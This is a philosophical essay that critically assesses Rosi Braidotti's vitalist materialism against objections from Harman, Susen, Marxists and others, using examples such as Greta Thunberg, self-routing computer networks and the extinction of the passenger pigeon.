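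The objection about change is the one Harman made to Barad, that a thing with nothing in reserve beyond its current relations could never change. Harman takes his own model of change from the biologist Lynn Margulis, who argued that complex cells arose when some microbes began living permanently inside others. On this model, most encounters leave a thing much as it was, but a few mergers transform it. This is a good account of why deep change is rare, but a weaker argument for reserves, because a relation with another microbe transformed the host cell.

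The political conclusion is that a person made entirely of relations within a system could never interrupt it, which would leave the Yellow Vests, Black Lives Matter and Greta Thunberg unexplained. The proposed alternative is a subject modelled on the guest in ancient Greece, where the custom of *xenia*, or hospitality, bound guest and host to each other without making the guest one of the family. Such a subject opens itself to others selectively, and can refuse them because it holds part of itself back.

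In *Anthropos Redux* (2016), Braidotti complains that critics have often misunderstood or dismissed monism, and she defends it as a basis for political subjects. Her usual formula is that "we" are in this together but are not one and the same. She uses it in the Yale lectures, in *Posthuman Knowledge* (2019), and in the full title of a 2020 essay, *‘We’ May Be in This Together*, where she adds that not all of "us" are human. In the lectures she adds that this togetherness "is not given, it has to be constructed", so the formula describes a political task as well as a shared matter.

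In *What is Posthuman Epistemology?*, a review of the 2019 book, Apata doubts that Braidotti has managed the task. Apata asks how Western feminist ideas address the problems of women in the global South, and objects that Braidotti glosses over real differences between the fields she wants to unite. Even if Braidotti could satisfy Apata, the formula would only assert that people differ, without explaining what makes two people distinct individuals if both are variations on one matter.

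The concept of the virtual helps her more. In the Yale lectures she describes the present as both what we are ceasing to be and what we are becoming, and says that people act politically by mobilizing "resources that have been left untapped in the present". Saying "no" to present conditions means both "I prefer not to" and "I desire otherwise". Because her subject has untapped resources, its current relations do not exhaust it, contrary to the object-oriented argument. She and Harman both believe that there is more to a person than present dealings reveal. Harman thinks this surplus is an essence that no relation can reach, whereas Braidotti thinks it consists of capacities that people can discover and use, usually with others.

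Braidotti's version is more useful for explaining dissent. When Thunberg first sat down outside the Swedish parliament in August 2018, she was alone, but she depended on climate scientists for her argument and on having a school to strike from. Saying that she also had a hidden essence would add little. But the virtual does not explain why she acted and her classmates did not, if the same untapped resources were all around them. Harman cannot explain this either, because he puts the relevant part of Thunberg beyond anyone's reach.

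To say that the capacity was Thunberg's, Braidotti needs a boundary between one person and the next. She has one in the *Frieze* interview, where she tells Vermeulen that the limits of your skin are the limits of your perception. She calls the skin porous, and she mentions it only to show that speculative realists cannot leave their bodies. But if skin separates one perceiver from another, each can also have memories and abilities that the others lack. That is enough to explain how one person can refuse what everyone around her accepts, provided Braidotti admits that bodies are more separate than her talk of constant flows suggests.

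## Is her vitalism still materialism?

The constant flows in Braidotti's philosophy are flows of matter, but she also calls them flows of life. In *The Posthuman* (2013), she calls the resulting "vitalist materialism" a "staggering combination". A century ago most biologists would have called it a contradiction. Whether it is one depends on which of at least three claims she means by vitalism.

Some vitalists believed that living things contain a special force. In 1891 the German biologist Hans Driesch shook apart the two cells of a sea urchin embryo and found that each could grow into a complete, smaller larva. A machine cut in half can't do that, so Driesch concluded that something non-physical directs an embryo's growth. Biologists now explain such results by signals between cells.

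Other vitalists hold that all matter, including stones, is alive. Driesch did not share this view, since he needed a special force only because he thought matter was inert.

The claim that matter can organize itself without a designer is much more modest. A thin layer of oil heated from below can form a regular pattern of six-sided cells. Nobody arranges the cells, and hardly anybody would say the oil is alive.

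### How her wording slides

Braidotti is most consistent in claiming that matter organizes itself. *A Theoretical Framework for the Critical Posthumanities* (Braidotti, 2018) bases its account of knowledge on "the primacy of intelligent and self-organizing matter", and similar phrases recur throughout her work. She rejects, at least as a doctrine, the idea of a special force that animates matter. If there is only one matter and nothing outside it, no such force can be added to it. She also distances herself from Christian reverence for life and from ecologists who treat the Earth as a single sacred organism.

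It is harder to tell whether she thinks all matter is alive. She wavers in *The Posthuman*, as she does in her Yale lectures. She starts from Spinoza's "unity of all matter" and supports it with scientific findings about the structure of living matter. By the end of the paragraph she is writing about "the unity of all living matter". A few pages later she credits molecular biologists with showing that matter organizes itself, and explains that matter is intelligent because "informational codes" drive it. But molecular biologists found a code in cells, not in nonliving matter, so her evidence supports a claim about organisms rather than the claim she makes about matter.

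The meaning of *zoe*, her word for life beyond the human, widens in the same way. In *Anthropos Redux* (2016), Braidotti uses it for the life of animals and plants, and a few pages later for "the virtual forces of Life". In the chapter on death in *The Posthuman*, life is "cosmic energy", and *zoe* "aims essentially at self-perpetuation". A force that has aims and animates whatever it passes through sounds much like Driesch's, except that Braidotti's is everywhere.

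It is also unclear whether *zoe* thinks. In an interview in *The Amoderns* (Davis and Braidotti 2016), Heather Davis quotes an earlier definition of *zoe* as "the mindless vitality of Life". Yet Braidotti calls self-organizing matter intelligent. The two descriptions are compatible if "intelligent" means only that matter responds to its surroundings in an orderly way, without a mind. On that reading, she is claiming only that matter organizes itself.

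This reading does not fit everything Braidotti writes, because she also says that matter is "driven by the desire for self-expression". She is adapting Spinoza, who held that each thing strives to go on existing, though he did not mean that each thing wants to. He also wrote in the *Ethics* that all individual things are animate in different degrees, so Braidotti can cite him for the view that everything is alive in some sense. He gives less support to the idea that everything desires, because in the same book he reserved the word "desire" for striving that is aware of itself.

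### Is a computer network alive?

The sociologist Susen (2022), in *Reflections on the (Post-)Human Condition*, reports that for Braidotti organic beings and computational networks together form a "living continuum". It is not obvious what this implies about a computer network that can route messages around a failed machine without an operator telling it how.

It organizes itself in a modest sense, since new routes emerge without a central plan, although engineers wrote the rules the machines follow. It fails the stricter test of Maturana and Varela, which Bryant borrowed, because it does not make its own chips or cables. Braidotti knows that Varela counted only organisms as self-producing, and she sides with Guattari, who extended the idea to machines. She adds that machines develop through "generations", but a new generation of servers comes from the company that designs it and the miners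 who dig up the copper, not from the previous generation.

Braidotti could reply that the company and the miners belong to the system too. The whole would then produce its own parts and contain living things, namely people. This is a sensible meaning for "living continuum", but it doesn't make the network itself alive, just as tooth enamel is part of a living animal but has no living cells in it.

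In *The Posthuman* she seems to accept this, since she counts machines as inorganic matter. Braidotti (2019) goes further and speaks of living matter "in its organic and technological variables", which makes technology a form of living matter. The network doesn't support this stronger claim, because an operator can switch it off for a month and restart it unharmed, which is impossible with a living animal such as a mouse.

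Susen thinks that much depends on what Braidotti counts as a subject. If cells, seeds and machines all count, he argues, the word refers to "everything and nothing". He also warns of a "vitalist relativism" that would give human rights the same standing as the supposed rights of any other being, including a technological one.

Susen's complaint about the word is fair, but his warning is less so, because Braidotti does not give machines the moral standing that worries him. In *The Posthuman* she discusses a drone that might fire on a house where a target is hiding among civilians. She accepts that such machines are becoming autonomous, but calls the technology "normatively neutral" and leaves open whether a machine's decisions could ever be moral ones. Susen is right, though, that she needs to explain what makes people responsible for their actions, since it can't be vitality if the drone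 has it too.

### Reading life into matter

The oldest objection to views like hers is that they project life or mind onto matter. We know desire and intelligence from animals, especially ourselves, but most of the matter in the universe is gas, dust and rock, which show no sign of either. Anyone who says that matter as such desires therefore mistakes features of a small and recent part for features of the whole. A materialist should instead explain how desire arose from matter that had none. Meillassoux's complaint about Deleuze is a version of this objection.

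Braidotti's answer is monism. She can say that people who talk of projection still think like Descartes, separating dead matter from a mind that lends it life. If there is only one matter, human desire is already something matter does.

This answers the comparison with Driesch, who did add something to matter, but not the charge of projection. A monist can still misdescribe matter, for example by concluding that all of it is wet because the sea is. Braidotti's argument shows that matter *can* live and desire, since some of it does. She needs a further argument to show that all of it does, and a geologist would not accept Spinoza's remark about degrees as one.

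Braidotti could give up the talk of desire and keep self-organization, for which there is plenty of evidence. But this would weaken her ethics. In *Anthropos Redux*, she proposes an ethics that "values zoe in itself". It's much harder to see why anyone should value self-organization in itself than why someone might value life, because a hurricane organizes itself and nobody owes it any care.

### The Marxist complaint

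In her discussion with Davis, Braidotti also says that Marxists "attack us to say that we don't have a politics". Their argument begins with Marx's claim that production and ownership shape the rest of society. Ownership is stable, since a family can replace every worker and machine in its factory and still own it. On this view, a philosopher who describes the world as flows and temporary pauses will tend to see such arrangements as passing effects, and so will miss how they shape society.

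Critics often say something similar about Jane Bennett, who deliberately sets human inequality aside to concentrate on things. Braidotti does address inequality, and in *Anthropos Redux* she insists that analyses of power are "more necessary than ever". In *The Posthuman* she argues that companies now invest in the "informational power of living matter", drawing on Melinda Cooper's study of how biotechnology firms turn life into a source of surplus. She returns to the underpaid workers of the digital economy, and takes up the historian Dipesh Chakrabarty's question of whether climate change is really a common human problem when rich countries emit so much more carbon than poor ones. She also complains that some of the best-known political theorists of capitalism, including Michael Hardt and Antonio Negri, give too little attention to science.

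Braidotti certainly writes about capitalism, but it is less clear that her vitalism helps to explain it. One of her examples is the oncomouse, a mouse that Harvard researchers engineered to develop cancer and the university patented in 1988. The animal's cells would divide in the same way without a patent, but the patent explains why DuPont, which had the licence, could charge other laboratories for using the mice. A Marxist would make the same point about her remark that data banks are "the true capital today", because a data bank earns money only if somebody owns it and can keep other people out. Braidotti can accept all of this, but it comes from theories of property and labour, not from her theory of matter.

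She counters that her critics misdescribe their own position. She tells Davis that Marxist-Leninists always assume they stand outside capitalism and can say at which point it will break. She thinks it wiser to begin by admitting that "we are a part of capitalism". This is the politics of location again, and she applies it to herself when she says that, as a professor, she is an agent of the knowledge economy.

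This argument is a good reply to a party leader who claims to know where history is going, but it does not work against Marx, who expected capitalism's opponents to come from inside it because factories bring workers together. A critic's position also does not settle whether the critic's explanation is correct.

The reply also raises a problem for Braidotti, who says in the same interview that capitalism "doesn't break, it bends". Susen asks how a critique that belongs to the system can avoid being absorbed by it. He finds her scholars both complicit in capitalism and critical of it, and thinks a critical theory has to work out the conditions under which people could free themselves from within it. Braidotti begins to do this when she points out that markets can exist without capitalism and mentions the digital commons and Indigenous economies. But when she asks who would pay for the university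 she would like, she looks to private companies, and then admits that most of them won't listen.

### What is lost in an extinction

Another objection concerns violence. For one creature to harm another, the victim must exist independently of the harm. Spinoza thought that only an external cause can destroy a thing, which implies that something exists outside it. If relations come first and bodies are merely their results, the objection goes, then the relation between attacker and victim produced them both, and we can no longer say who did what to whom. By the same reasoning, a philosopher who recognizes only matter and its relations would have nothing to mourn when a species dies out, because matter cannot become extinct.

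The argument assumes that Braidotti's theory has no bodies, but it does. In *Anthropos Redux*, she describes subjects as "bound or individuated entities" that hold together for a time, and she wants her ethics to find out "how much bodies can take". Even if relations come first, there can still be victims. A child exists because of a relation between two other people, and someone can still hurt the child. In *The Posthuman*, Braidotti also writes at length about war, poverty and automated weapons, and she treats extinction as a political question about which species people allow to survive.

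The objection has more force against what she says about death. An individual's death is not final, she writes there, "as zoe carries on, relentlessly". This may console a person afraid of dying, but it is strange to say about a species. In the nineteenth century there were billions of passenger pigeons in North America. Commercial hunters used the telegraph to follow the flocks and sent the birds to city markets by rail, and the last known pigeon died in the Cincinnati Zoo in 1914. *Zoe* carried on, because bacteria multiplied in the dead bird and other birds ate the acorns that the pigeons would have eaten. If *zoe* is what has value, it is hard to explain what was lost when the species died out.

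Davis asked Braidotti what *zoe* contributes to her thinking in a time of extinction. Braidotti answered that ideas are "as mortal and vulnerable as physical species", and went on to talk about shrinking political hopes and the neglect of monism in American universities. Her own example counts against the comparison, because by her account scholars overlooked monism for about thirty years and then took it up again. They could do so because Spinoza's books had survived, but nobody can bring back an extinct species this way.

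She has the material for a better answer. In *The Posthuman* she objects to animal-rights theorists who extend human values to other species, partly because this "denies the specificity of animals altogether". If the specificity of animals matters, then a world without passenger pigeons has lost something that no amount of other life can replace. Then the kinds of living thing have value, as well as the force that runs through them. Susen makes a related demand on behalf of humans when he asks her to say what distinguishes one species from another. Her egalitarianism doesn't forbid this, since he himself quotes her on the "respective degrees of intelligence, ability, and creativity of all organisms". She can count species as equal in worth and still say how they differ, though she rarely does.

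### Three tests for a materialist

If a materialist is someone who thinks that only matter exists, Braidotti is one. She would still be one if she held that every stone is alive, as long as she took life to be an activity of the stone's matter rather than something added from outside. Only belief in a separate life force would rule her out, and she denies that there is one.

But her monism alone does not make her vitalism materialist, because someone can believe that there is only one kind of substance without believing that it is matter. Spinoza thought that his single substance was as much thought as physical extension, but Braidotti calls it matter. The more desire and intelligence she attributes to matter, the less informative the name becomes, because someone who believed that everything is mind could accept much the same description. Harman avoids this difficulty by calling his own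 view "immaterialism".

Marx's standard is stricter, since he wanted material production to explain society. Braidotti meets it only in part. She describes how companies profit from living things and who does the badly paid work, but the explanations don't come from her vitalism and would still hold if it were false. She might not mind, because she thinks Marxists were wrong to look for a single force driving history.

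The remaining test is whether matter is independent of mind, which was half of Meillassoux's definition. Braidotti clearly thinks that matter existed before people and does not need them. If by "intelligent" she means only self-organizing, she passes. If she means that all matter has something like a mind, then matter is independent of our minds but not of mind altogether, and many materialists would say that she is no longer a materialist. In *Anthropos Redux*, Braidotti claims as an advantage of monism that it overcomes "the classical opposition between materialism and idealism". But someone who has overcome that opposition is no longer a materialist in the sense opposed to idealism. To remain one, she would have to use "intelligent" in the weaker sense.
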